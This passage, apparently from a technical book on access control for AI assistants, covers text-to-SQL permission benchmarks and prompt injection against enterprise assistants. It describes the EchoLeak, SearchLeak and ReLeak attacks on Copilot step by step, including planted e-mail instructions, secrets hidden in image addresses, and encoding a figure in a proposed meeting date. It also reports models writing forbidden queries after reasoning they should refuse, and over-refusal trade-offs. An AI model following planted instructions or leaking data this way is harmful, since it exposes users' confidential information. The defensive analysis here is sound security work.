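Changing permissions make the rule hard to maintain, and Bhatt and colleagues leave this problem for future work. If Ben loses access to just one of the training documents, he has to stop using the model until the firm retrains it without that document. Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 documents, and each month Ben has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing access to any given one. If these events are independent, the chance that he loses the right to use the model within a month is:

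```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%
```

Fine-tuning therefore suits material that rarely changes and that many people may read, such as the holiday rules. Salaries change often and few people may see them, so the firm should leave them in the database and let the assistant look them up when somebody asks.

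## Turning questions into SQL under access rules

When the assistant looks up a salary in the database, a language model writes the query. The proof's fourth premise was that enforcement doesn't depend on the model's compliance. That premise holds here if the firm relies on the database to refuse forbidden queries, but not if it relies on the model never to write them.

Suppose Ben asks for Dana's bank account number. The model may decline, or it may write a query for the account column. If the assistant connects to PostgreSQL as Ben, the database rejects that query because he doesn't have permission to read the column. If the assistant connects under an account that can read everything, the same query returns the number, so the data is protected only if the model declines to write the query.

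### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration of the difference in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, first posted in 2023. They built a job-listings site with a chatbot that used LangChain. This toolkit sends the user's question to a model, runs the SQL the model writes and gives the model the result to put into words. The chatbot's account could read and change every table. With LangChain's standard prompt, a user could delete a table, change someone else's phone number or list all the users just by asking.

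The researchers then added rules to the prompt that prohibited such queries. Carefully worded requests bypassed the rules in all 30 runs with GPT-3.5, for both reading and writing. The same kinds of attack worked on the four other models that could reliably run both versions of the chatbot, although GPT-4 required more elaborate wording.

Two of the defences tested by Pedro and colleagues didn't depend on a model. A read-only database role stopped the attacks that changed data. To prevent unauthorised reading, a program rewrote each query, replacing every sensitive table with a subquery containing only the user's own rows. A request for everybody's e-mail address then returned only one address. They wrote this program because they thought database permissions were too coarse, applying only to whole tables. But PostgreSQL also has column grants and row-level security, which provide much the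 same protection inside the database.

Those models are long out of date, but later work supports the diagnosis. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) trace the same pattern through eight kinds of web vulnerability. They conclude that the model usually passes an attacker's input to a component that accepts the model's output without checking it, rather than creating the weakness itself. Their experiment covered requests to internal servers, not SQL, and the seven models they tested differed widely in how easily an attacker could manipulate them. Choosing a model that is harder to manipulate therefore reduces how often attacks succeed, but a successful attack can still do whatever the system's permissions allow.

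### Violation rates on ordinary questions

Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, measured how often. They started from three public collections of questions with reference SQL: Spider; BIRD, which has larger and messier databases; and LiveSQLBench, which includes requests to change data. For each of the 53 databases, a language model invented plausible roles, such as a sales analyst, with permissions for particular columns and operations. At least three of four annotators had to approve each set of roles.

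Pairing the questions with the roles gave 21,502 instances. A program worked out which permissions each reference query needed and marked the instance as allowed if the role had all of them. The model received the question, the database's structure and the role's permissions in its prompt, and could either refuse or write SQL. There were six possible outcomes:

| Model's response | Allowed question | Forbidden question |
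|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Over-refusal | Proper refusal |
| SQL within the role's permissions | Correct or wrong | Violation with a correct or wrong result |
| SQL beyond the role's permissions | Violation with a correct or wrong result | Violation with a correct or wrong result |

The violation rate is the share of all instances that end in either kind of violation:

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
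|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.61% | 10.49% | 17.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.89% | 7.70% | 13.28% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.68% | 65.10% | 82.03% |

Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model trained to write SQL, hardly ever refuses, so its violation rates are close to the shares of forbidden instances in the three collections, about 47%, 65% and 76%. For the other two models, the rates understate how often they fail to refuse a forbidden question, because the total includes allowed questions. On LiveSQLBench, GPT-5 failed to refuse up to about 23% of the forbidden questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to about 17%. Across the models tested, violations became more common as queries joined more tables.

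However, not every violation is a leak. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed an average of 194 violations per pass through 1,534 questions. In about 126 of these, the model should have refused but wrote SQL that used only permitted columns. A restricted database would have run those queries, and Ben would have got an answer to a somewhat different question from his own. In about 69 cases, the SQL used real columns that the role wasn't allowed to read. A restricted connection would return an error for these queries, which Fei and Yang point out is safe but not useful, because the user gets neither an answer nor a proper refusal. If the system connected through an account with full access, the same queries could expose forbidden data.

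These are 2025 models. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported newer results on the Spider and BIRD parts of the benchmark in October 2026. Violation rates were 2.04% and 7.00% respectively for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 5.18% and 8.93% for MiniMax-M3. DeepSeek's older V3.2 reasoning model had already scored 2.11% and 8.82%, so V4-Pro improved on it only a little. GLM-5.3's reported 6.40% on BIRD is doubtful because, according to the same table, it refused only 78% of forbidden questions, which would imply a rate of about 14% under the benchmark's definition.

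The lowest violation rates came from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that Su and colleagues trained for the task. They also developed the software around it, which learned to check every table and column in a query and to repair queries that failed. Violations fell from 5.72% to 1.57% on Spider and from 12.64% to 5.65% on BIRD, perhaps partly because the system had become more likely to refuse. They didn't run LiveSQLBench, where the earlier rates were highest. They also didn't test current models from OpenAI and Anthropic on this task, and those may do better. At 1.57%, 10,000 questions a day would still mean 157 violations, although forbidden questions are probably much rarer among a firm's staff than in the benchmark.

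### Remedies that still rely on a model

A model may interpret a rule correctly and still break it. Fei and Yang found that Snowflake-R1-7b often concluded in its written reasoning that it should refuse, then produced a query anyway. Earlier researchers called this the "refusal cliff". One suggested cause is that training rewards completing tasks more than following a policy.

In Fei and Yang's example, a user without permission to change audit records asks the model to mark some of them as overdue. According to the model's reasoning, this requires an update, but its final query only reads the table. This is a weak illustration, since there is nothing about permissions in the printed reasoning, and Fei and Yang don't report how often such failures occur. But it shows that the reasoning may not match the query that reaches the database, so a firm that monitors the reasoning would still have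 to check the SQL.

Hiding forbidden columns from the model, instead of telling it not to use them, had mixed results on BIRD. The violation rate of one DeepSeek model fell from 50% to 40%, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 13% to 27%. GPT-5-mini more often substituted columns it could see, and its attempts to use real but forbidden columns roughly doubled, from about 69 to 144, even though the prompt no longer listed them. BIRD's databases are public, so the model may have seen them in training. A firm's own column names would probably be harder to guess.

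Fine-tuning mainly taught the models to refuse. When Fei and Yang trained an eight-billion-parameter model on Spider questions, its violations on Spider fell from 50% to 6%. But the trained model also wrongly refused allowed questions in 20% of all instances, and the share of allowed questions it answered correctly and within the rules fell from 61% to 45%. On BIRD, that share fell from 38% to 17%. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some models and made others worse.

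*Role-Conditioned Refusals* tested a system in which one model writes the SQL and a second compares it with the policy, then permits or denies it. With GPT-4o-mini as both models, the system refused 86% of forbidden requests on Spider, compared with 71% when one model did everything. On BIRD, it refused 95%, but more than a fifth of its refusals were mistaken. Longer policies made the checker less reliable. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken refusals and is 1 for a perfect system, fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. That is a problem for a large firm, whose policy may cover thousands of columns.

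Long conversations can also defeat an access policy that is placed in the model's context. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems for data analysis, including commercial services from Databricks and Google. In one type of attack, the user submits many complex requests until the results crowd the policy out of the context, and then repeats a request that the system refused earlier. At least three of the six systems had this weakness. Database grants don't, because the database applies them to every query regardless of how many came before.

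### Constrained decoding

Ordinary code can also control the model while it writes. A language model produces SQL one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) adds a program that tracks which part of the query the model has reached. Wherever a column name comes next, the program sets the scores of forbidden names to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. If no permitted column is left, the program stops the query and returns a refusal.

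The rules can depend on how a query uses a column:

| Column policy | Show its values | Use it in a condition | Use it in a count, sum or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition only | No | Yes | No |
| Aggregate only | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | No | No |

Suppose the firm wants managers to see average salaries but not individual ones, so it makes the salary column aggregate-only. When Ben asks what his team earns, the model would normally begin with `SELECT salary`, but the program doesn't allow the bare column name there. It still allows `SELECT AVG(salary)`, so Ben may get an average instead of a refusal. A PostgreSQL column grant can't express this rule, but a function that runs with its owner's rights can.

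Three open models using the method produced no policy violations on three sets of questions. On Miyamoto and colleagues' adapted version of Spider, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B produced a permitted, working query for 88.7% of questions. When the same model had only the written rules, it did so for 50.1% of questions, and 30.7% of its outputs broke the policy. Claude Opus 4.5, also given only written rules, broke them on 20.41% of the Spider questions and 17.80% of the BIRD questions.

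A firm can't use this method with Claude, because the method has to change the model's token scores. The firm can instead check each finished query and ask the model to try again if the query fails. With up to three retries, Claude Opus 4.5's violation rate fell to 0.48% on Spider and 5.02% on BIRD. Rejecting any query that still failed the check would bring the rate to zero but lead to more refusals.

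The zero in Miyamoto and colleagues' results follows from the design, as long as the program tracks the SQL correctly. The program covers only basic SQL, without features such as window functions or queries joined by `UNION`, and checks each query separately. An aggregate-only rule also needs a minimum group size, since the average salary of one person is her salary. The rule applies only to queries that the model writes, so it doesn't restrict someone who connects to the database directly.

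A permitted query also doesn't always answer the question. With a larger Qwen model, the method gave the same result as the reference query for only 48.2% of the allowed Spider questions and 18.2% of the allowed BIRD questions. Constrained decoding therefore seems most useful in front of a database that already enforces access rules, where it can give users a useful answer in some cases instead of an error message.

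### What a free choice of queries adds

The firm's old web page ran one fixed query. An assistant that writes its own SQL lets Ben ask many other questions, even if every query runs with his permissions.

Ben may learn how the database is organised. The web page never showed him table names, but a text-to-SQL model usually receives a description of the tables and may repeat it. A name like `redundancies_march` is revealing even if he can't read any of the table's rows. Removing such names from the prompt helps only partly, because PostgreSQL normally lets every user query the system catalogs, which list tables and columns and also contain the row rules. Ben could find the text of `who_reads` there and see that it gives Ana access to everything. He can also test guesses at column names, because PostgreSQL returns "permission denied" for a real column he may not read but a different error for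 one that doesn't exist. The application can block catalog queries and show the same message for both errors.

He can also ask for something very expensive. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to compare every customer with every similar customer in a table of 30 million rows:

```
pairs to compare = 30 million × 30 million = 900 trillion
time at 100 million comparisons a second ≈ 104 days
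```

The query would run out of memory long before that and could slow the database for everyone else, without breaking any access rule. Ben's row rule partly protects `staff`, since comparing his ten rows with each other gives only 100 pairs, but it doesn't help with large tables that everyone may read.

Many small queries can also add up to a heavy load. Wang and colleagues describe a request to keep refining a search until it misses nothing, which gives the assistant no stopping point. In another example, the user asks for a defect rate in both SQL and Python and wants the results to match. SQL divides 37 by 1,000 as whole numbers and returns 0, while Python returns 0.037, so the assistant keeps trying to reconcile them. The Databricks service was among the systems more exposed to endless chains of queries.

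The remedy is to limit how long each query may run and how many queries each question may trigger. PostgreSQL can stop a statement that runs too long, but a model that writes arbitrary SQL can change that limit, just as it can change a session variable holding Ben's name. The application should therefore time each query itself and cancel any that runs too long.

Free choice of queries also opens side channels. The web page accepted only a name, so Ben could not have used it for the timing attack by Espiritu and Cash, which needs conditions on ranges of values. An assistant that accepts any condition lets him run those queries. If managers need only a few kinds of answer, the firm can avoid much of this risk by having the model choose from a list of fixed queries and fill in the blanks, though managers then can't ask questions that nobody planned for.

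### Misleading answers from filtered rows

Suppose the average salary is 61,000 in the whole company and 52,000 on Ben's team. Ben asks the assistant for the company's average salary, and the model writes a sensible query:

```
SELECT avg(salary) FROM staff;
```

PostgreSQL applies `who_reads`, averages Ben's ten rows and returns 52,000. The model receives only that number and presents it to him as the company's average salary. The answer reveals no hidden data, but it is false, and nothing in the result shows this.

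Silent filtering was less of a problem on the old web page, where a programmer could put "Your team" above the figures. The assistant instead writes its own description and tends to take the wording from the question. If Ben asks whether anyone in finance earns more than 100,000, the filtered query finds no rows and the assistant says no.

In *Extending Query Rewriting Techniques for Fine-Grained Access Control* (2004), Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues called this kind of filtering the Truman model, after *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know his world is artificial. The database replaces the real data with the part the user may see and runs the query on that, without telling the user. Rizvi and colleagues proposed a non-Truman model, in which the database runs the query as written only if it can be answered from the data the user is authorised to see, and otherwise rejects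 it.

With D for the whole database, V for Ben's visible set and q for his query, the two models are:

```
Truman:      return q(V)
non-Truman:  return q(D) if every database with the same V
             gives the same result; otherwise reject q
```

Both models satisfy noninterference for the answer itself, but only the non-Truman model guarantees that the answer is the true result of the query. Ben's query for the company average fails the non-Truman test, because a raise for the Dana in finance would change the average without changing anything Ben may read. His query for the average among employees he manages passes. No program can make this decision correctly for every SQL query, so a practical version has to reject some queries it could safely have answered.

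The correct answer to Ben therefore depends on what the firm has authorised. If it lets managers see the company average through a function that runs with its owner's rights, the answer is 61,000. If it doesn't, the assistant can refuse or answer a narrower question: "The average for the 10 employees whose records you may read is 52,000. I can't give you the company average." That reply is safe because it depends only on the records Ben may read and the access rules. "Based on 10 of 1,000 records" would be unsafe unless he is allowed to know how many people work there. For the question about finance, the assistant should say that it found nobody in the records Ben may read, and use the same words whether or not such a person exists.

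Ordinary code should add this qualification, since the number 52,000 gives the model no sign that the database left anything out. PostgreSQL has a function that reports whether row rules apply to a table for the current user. PostgreSQL also has a crude non-Truman setting, which makes a query fail if a row rule would otherwise apply to it. On its own, this setting is too strict for Ben, because it would also reject questions about his own team.

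A note about rows doesn't help when the model has changed the question, as GPT-5-mini did by using only permitted columns. If Ben asks about total pay but may not read the table of bonuses, the model might add up salaries and call the result total pay. Models also misread questions when they have full access. The best published accuracy on BIRD that Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found for *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* was 81.67%, so nearly one query in five gave the wrong result. Newer systems may do better, but Ben would struggle to catch such mistakes because he can't check the answer against records he isn't allowed to see. The assistant can at least show him which columns and conditions it used.

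## Instructions hidden in retrieved text, and who receives the answer

The first four premises of the proof concern what goes into an answer, and the fifth concerns where the answer goes. Correct read permissions can't guarantee the fifth. When Ana asks the assistant to summarise this week's support tickets, an instruction hidden in Cleo's ticket can lead it to look up salaries with Ana's permissions, much as in the Supabase demonstration. If the assistant then sends the salaries to a web address that Cleo controls, Cleo gets them even though every permission check gave the right result.

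The theorem still holds here, but it limits only what Ana sees as the asker and guarantees nothing about what Cleo sees.

The attack works only if Cleo's text gets into the context, the model follows it, and the data has a way out. A firm can rarely prevent the first, because reading tickets and e-mails from outsiders is part of the assistant's job. Most defences are therefore designed to stop the model from following the text or to stop the data from leaving.

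### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which the firm's old web page prevents with a parameterised query. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection.

His main reason is that SQL already separates instructions from data, and a parameterised query enforces that separation, while a language model receives both as one series of tokens. Developers can train a model to give instructions priority, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but these methods add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. Blocking known attack phrases is even weaker, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

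David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the text can use any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. If a firm can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many unprotected websites.

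He predicts that a complete fix may never exist, but gives no measurements. His prediction applies only to what happens inside the model, so software outside it can still keep instructions and data apart, as some of the designs below do.

### Five flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, shows users only data they have permission to read, but since 2025 security researchers have disclosed several ways for an outsider to extract that data.

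Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the first. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can send e-mail to its employees, and Copilot searches their mailboxes. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee a long e-mail that covered many workplace topics, such as leave and induction, and repeated the same instructions under each heading. Once the software had cut the e-mail into chunks, at least one chunk was likely to be close to whatever the employee asked about.
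2. The employee asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieved one of the planted chunks together with internal material.
3. The model followed the instructions, chose the most sensitive item in its context and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, which sent the address, and the secret in it, out of the company.

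Microsoft had defences against this. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the e-mail never mentioned AI and its instructions seemed meant for the human recipient. Copilot removed external links and images from its answers, but missed some less common ways of writing them. The web page allowed browsers to load images only from approved sites, but one approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so Microsoft's own server delivered the data to the attacker. The e-mail also included an instruction to Copilot not to cite it as a source.

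The attack could expose anything in the context, including earlier parts of the conversation. Ravia compares the model to a high-privilege program that a less privileged program uses to reach protected resources, much the same fault as in Hardy's compiler. In their academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) add that the attacker didn't have to log in to anything. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

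*SearchLeak*, which Taler (2026) wrote for the security company Varonis, describes an attack of the same name that needed one click. The attacker sent the victim a link whose address contained instructions for Copilot. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, Copilot could treat that text as an instruction, search the data the victim was authorised to read and put the results into outgoing requests. The material at risk included e-mails, private files and one-time login codes. The planted text came from the link's address, not a retrieved document, so a defence that distrusts only retrieved documents would have missed it.

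Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies SearchLeak as command injection, a category for software that fails to neutralise special elements in a command. The label is only partly helpful because an instruction in plain English may contain no special elements, such as the quotation mark that ends a text value in SQL. According to The Next Web, Taler had already used the same one-click technique against the personal version of Copilot. Microsoft patched that flaw in January 2026, but SearchLeak still worked on the business version.

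On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks that needed no click. The team behind EchoLeak, now part of the network-security company Cato Networks, found them. Each again began with an e-mail that the victim never had to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three ways the data could leave: through an image, a file that Copilot created, or code that Copilot ran.

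| Flaw | What the victim did | Way out for the data | Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked an ordinary question | An image address, fetched by a Teams service | By 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Requests through Bing's image service | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Asked an ordinary question | A connection from the sandbox where Copilot runs code | 17 September 2026 |
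| ReLeak, files | Asked an ordinary question | A link in a document that Copilot created | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Asked an ordinary question | An image address, fetched by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

The file attack is the hardest for a user to notice. In a Russian-language news article, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, Antipov (2026) reports tests in which Microsoft's servers processed the new document in the background and sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. The code attack broke the explicit guarantee in Microsoft's documentation that the sandbox allowed no network traffic in or out.

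Nobody has reported a real attack using any of these flaws. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers. Microsoft lists SearchLeak as not exploited, and Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak when it published. Cato and Varonis sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft accepted the reports and fixed the flaws on its own servers. Customers would have had trouble spotting such an attack, because in most of these cases the data left through Microsoft's own services.

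The fixes closed particular routes. Microsoft had dealt with SearchLeak by early June 2026, but between 29 July and 20 August Cato reported three more routes, one of them through Bing again. Each new ability, such as creating files or running code, had created another way for data to leak.

The firm's own assistant could avoid these routes by showing answers as plain text, with no images or outside links, and having no tools for writing files, running code or sending messages. Only Ana would then receive the answer. She would lose some convenience, but ordinary code can enforce the restriction whatever the model writes. The restriction stops working once she asks for text to send to someone else.

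### A leak that passes a human reviewer

Bhatt and colleagues show how data can leave in a message that a person has read and approved. With Ana and Cleo in place of their characters, the example runs as follows:

1. Cleo e-mails Ana to ask for a meeting and for Ana to suggest a day. In text that Ana can't see, such as white letters on a white background, she asks the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month.
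2. Ana tells the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant searches Ana's mailbox using both her request and Cleo's e-mail, and finds that the revenue is $7 million.
4. It drafts a friendly reply proposing 7 May.
5. Ana sees nothing wrong with the date and sends it.

Ana's review fails because she checks the wording, which is harmless. To catch the leak, she would have to know which documents the assistant had read. A filter that scans outgoing messages for revenue figures would fail for the same reason. A detector also cannot rely on the request looking suspicious, because Ana's manager might e-mail her a proper request for the same figure, and the two requests would differ only in who is asking.

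Bhatt and colleagues give this as an illustration and don't report how often it works. But it's easy to calculate how much a harmless-looking reply can carry. Suppose the assistant may propose any half-hour slot in an eight-hour working day over the next year:

```
possible proposals     = 250 working days × 16 slots = 4,000
information in a reply = log2(4,000) ≈ 12 bits
salaries up to 200,000 = 4,000 steps of 50
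```

Cleo could therefore learn what Dana earns to within 50 from one appointment, though Ana might wonder about a meeting eleven months away. A longer reply can carry much more information in its choice of words.

### Only what every participant may read

The remedy proposed by Bhatt and colleagues is to check everyone's permissions before the model reads anything. If Ana asks for a reply to Cleo, the software may use only records that both of them may read:

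```
V(D, {Ana, Cleo}) = V(D, Ana) ∩ V(D, Cleo)
```

The proof then applies to Cleo too. Project X's revenue isn't in her visible set, so the search can't return it and the proposed date can't depend on it. Cleo's hidden instruction may still reach the model, but the model has nothing she isn't allowed to see. If Ana copies in a third person, the software has to check that person's permissions too, and for a shared document it has to check the permissions of everyone who can read it.

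The rule must also cover the conversation so far. If Ana asked about salaries earlier, the figures may still be in the context when she asks for the reply, so the assistant should start the draft in a fresh context. Ana's own request is an exception, because if she types a salary into it, she has chosen to use that figure.

This protection can remove most of the assistant's material, even inside the firm:

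| Who will read the answer | Personnel records the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1,000 |
| Ana and Ben | 10 |
| Ana, Ben and another manager | 0 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0 |

The third row is zero because Ben and the other manager have different teams, so there is no record that both may read.

When the assistant answers an outsider such as Cleo, it can use only public material and whatever she and Ana have already shared. Cleo isn't allowed to see Ana's calendar, so the assistant can't use it to suggest a free day, even though that part of Cleo's request was legitimate. The assistant also can't use a model fine-tuned on internal documents, and Bhatt and colleagues would have it use a general public model instead.

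They soften the rule by letting the owner of the information consent. If Ana reviews drafts before they go out, the assistant can ask her permission to use material that Cleo may not read. If it sends replies by itself, it has to leave that material out. Asking about the source is much better than asking Ana to approve the draft, because "Use Project X's revenue in a reply to Cleo?" would alert her at once, whereas a draft that mentions "7 May" would not. However, if the assistant asks about every calendar entry and old e-mail, she will probably start agreeing without reading.

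Consent can also be too broad. If Ana lets the assistant read her whole calendar, a planted instruction can make it encode information about one of her other appointments in the date it proposes. The firm can limit this with a function that returns only three free slots. The model then never receives the details of her other appointments, and its choice of slot carries at most log2(3), or about 1.6, bits.

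The rule as stated wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was asking for herself and was the only intended reader. To stop the attack, the software would have to count whoever wrote each retrieved text as a participant. David C relays a similar proposal, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is simple and strict, but it would stop Ana from asking whether the fee Cleo quotes in her ticket is higher than an employee's salary, because the question needs both an outsider's text and internal data.

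### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow designs try to keep such questions possible. They let the assistant combine the two sources, keep track of where each result came from and check it before it goes anywhere. Suppose the firm labels every value with the people who may read it and with whether it comes from a trusted source:

| Value | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo's fee, from her ticket | Ana, Cleo | No |
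| Salary, from `staff` | Ana | Yes |
| Difference between the two | Ana | No |

The last row follows from two rules. A person may read the result only if they may read every input, and the result is trusted only if every input is trusted. The assistant may show the difference to Ana, but if it tries to send the difference to Cleo, ordinary code checks the recipient against the label and blocks the message.

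CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines labels with a fixed plan. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. For Ana's ticket summary, the program might be:

```
tickets = read_tickets("this week")
summary = reader_model("Summarise these tickets", tickets)
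show(summary, to="Ana")
```

An interpreter runs the program, attaches the labels and checks the firm's policy before each use of a tool. The reader model is still as easy to confuse as any other, so Cleo can make the summary false. But she can't add a step that looks up salaries, because the first model wrote the program before anything read her ticket. The program is fixed and the ticket only supplies data to it, rather like a value in a parameterised query.

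FIDES, the Microsoft design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time rather than all at the start, so it can react to trusted results. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store the text in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then query a separate model about the text and restrict the form of the answer. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log2(k) bits, so a yes-or-no question limits the influence of Cleo's ticket on the plan to one bit. Before an important action, code can check that the decision rests on trusted information and that the recipients are allowed to read the data being sent.

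Both designs guarantee that the system's actions follow the stated policy, but not that its answers are correct. The guarantee holds only if the labels and the policy are right and the software tracks every route data can take.

Defences such as CaMeL and FIDES make some tasks impossible. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. It completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, while the same kind of system without a defence completed 84%. The models date from early 2025, and better ones would probably raise both figures, but they can't remove every loss. If Ana says "Do what Ben asks in his e-mail", CaMeL can't write the plan in advance because the plan is in the e-mail. FIDES can help when the next step depends on trusted results or on the answer to a narrow question about untrusted ones. If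 an outsider's e-mail contains the whole list of things to do, FIDES also has to refuse the important actions or ask Ana.

Labels also protect only the output channels that the software recognises. In EchoLeak, the answer went to an employee who was allowed to read everything in it, so a check on the recipient would have approved it. Her browser then sent the secret elsewhere through an image address. A label system would have stopped this only if it treated that address as a message to whoever runs the site. To stop the ReLeak file attack, the label would have had to stay on the saved document, and the background service would have had to enforce it minutes later.

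### Can encoded content evade the policy?

Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL doesn't stop their 7 May attack, and that people can evade its policies by hiding information in innocent text. They are right that a fixed plan isn't enough. The plan for drafting a reply to Cleo already includes searching Ana's mailbox, so Cleo only has to influence what the search looks for.

The claim about hidden information is less convincing and comes without a demonstration. In CaMeL, whatever the reader model writes inherits the labels of everything it read. If it read the revenue figure, the words "7 May" carry the revenue document's label. A policy that compares this label with the recipient would block the reply to Cleo, regardless of what the words mean.

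The criticism does apply to some ways of using the system. A policy that scans the text for secrets will miss the encoded figure, and so will Ana if the policy requires her approval but she sees only the draft. The firm might also have no policy for saving a draft, because it expects Ana to check it and send it herself. The warning therefore has to name the source, just as a request for consent does.

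When the check works, it has the same drawback as the all-participants rule. If the assistant reads Ana's private e-mails while drafting, the whole draft becomes private to Ana and can't go to Cleo without consent, even if it reveals nothing from those e-mails. Labels are more useful when Ana wants an answer for herself, because the model may then read everything she may read. For a reply to an outsider, checking permissions before the search is simpler. It also avoids the problem that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, where a blocked attempt can reveal one bit of a secret.

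### Detection filters

A filter that looks for planted instructions is much easier to add because it doesn't require labels, policies or a new design. It can stop careless attacks, but careful ones have succeeded against Copilot. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, and Faisal reports that, more than a year later, Microsoft's protections failed to block any of the three ReLeak attacks.

Tests of other defences gave similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including filters, against prompt injection and related attacks, and adapted their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates close to zero. The earlier rates were lower because the original tests mainly used fixed collections of known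 attacks, while a real attacker can change the wording until something works.

Even a much better filter would leave a firm with a difficult choice. Suppose it catches 99% of planted e-mails and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If an attacker sends 200 versions and each has an independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is:

```
1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%
```

If the firm's 1,000 employees each receive 50 e-mails a day, the filter would also hide 500 genuine messages a day from the assistant. A less strict filter would hide fewer genuine messages but let more attacks through.

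David C suggests watching for failed attempts, since an attacker will probably need several tries and failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. This helps most when the firm built the assistant itself and outsiders can't practise on a copy. With a commercial product, anyone can buy it and practise on their own account. The ReLeak researchers partly automated this practice. According to Antipov, they directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. An attacker who prepares this way may need to send the victim only one e-mail, and the earlier failures would be in the attacker's own logs.

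## What permitted answers can reveal

A firm can enforce every permission correctly and still disclose something it meant to keep secret. The noninterference proof doesn't cover mistaken permissions or inference from permitted data. It also doesn't apply when a firm wants people to ask questions about documents they aren't allowed to open, because the answers are supposed to depend on those documents.

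### Files open to the whole firm

In a comic sketch posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026, an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and suggests she plan around her job ending in February. The sketch is fictional, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security start-up Zenity, who says his company has seen "many cases" of AI agents giving employees important information they should not have had. Bargury gives no figures, and Zenity sells software for policing such agents.

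Copilot could do this without breaking its permission rule, because many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended. John says the usual causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft says this oversharing is one of the most common risks firms face when they introduce Copilot.

One view is that the permissions are at fault, not the assistant. Any employee could have opened the restructuring plan before Copilot arrived, so the firm should correct the file's ACL. Bargury argues that the assistant changes the risk, because firms built their permission systems for humans and assumed that enough friction would deter curious people, but an agent doesn't get tired or frustrated.

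Bargury is right about the risk. Suppose 1,000 employees may open the plan, and each has a small, independent chance of coming across it this month. If the assistant raises that chance from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance that at least one of them finds it changes as follows:

```
before: 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 10%
after:  1 − (1 − 1/100)^1,000    > 99.9%
```

These chances are invented, but the permission error is the same in both lines. Keyword search had already made documents exposed by such an error somewhat easier to find, but an employee still had to think of searching for "restructuring", whereas the woman in the sketch wasn't looking for secrets.

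The remedy is still to correct the permissions. Before connecting the assistant, the firm should look for files that everyone can open, starting with those about pay and dismissals. A tester can log in as a new employee and ask the assistant about both subjects. Until the review is finished, the firm can restrict the assistant to folders that someone has checked, even if the user has permission to open others.

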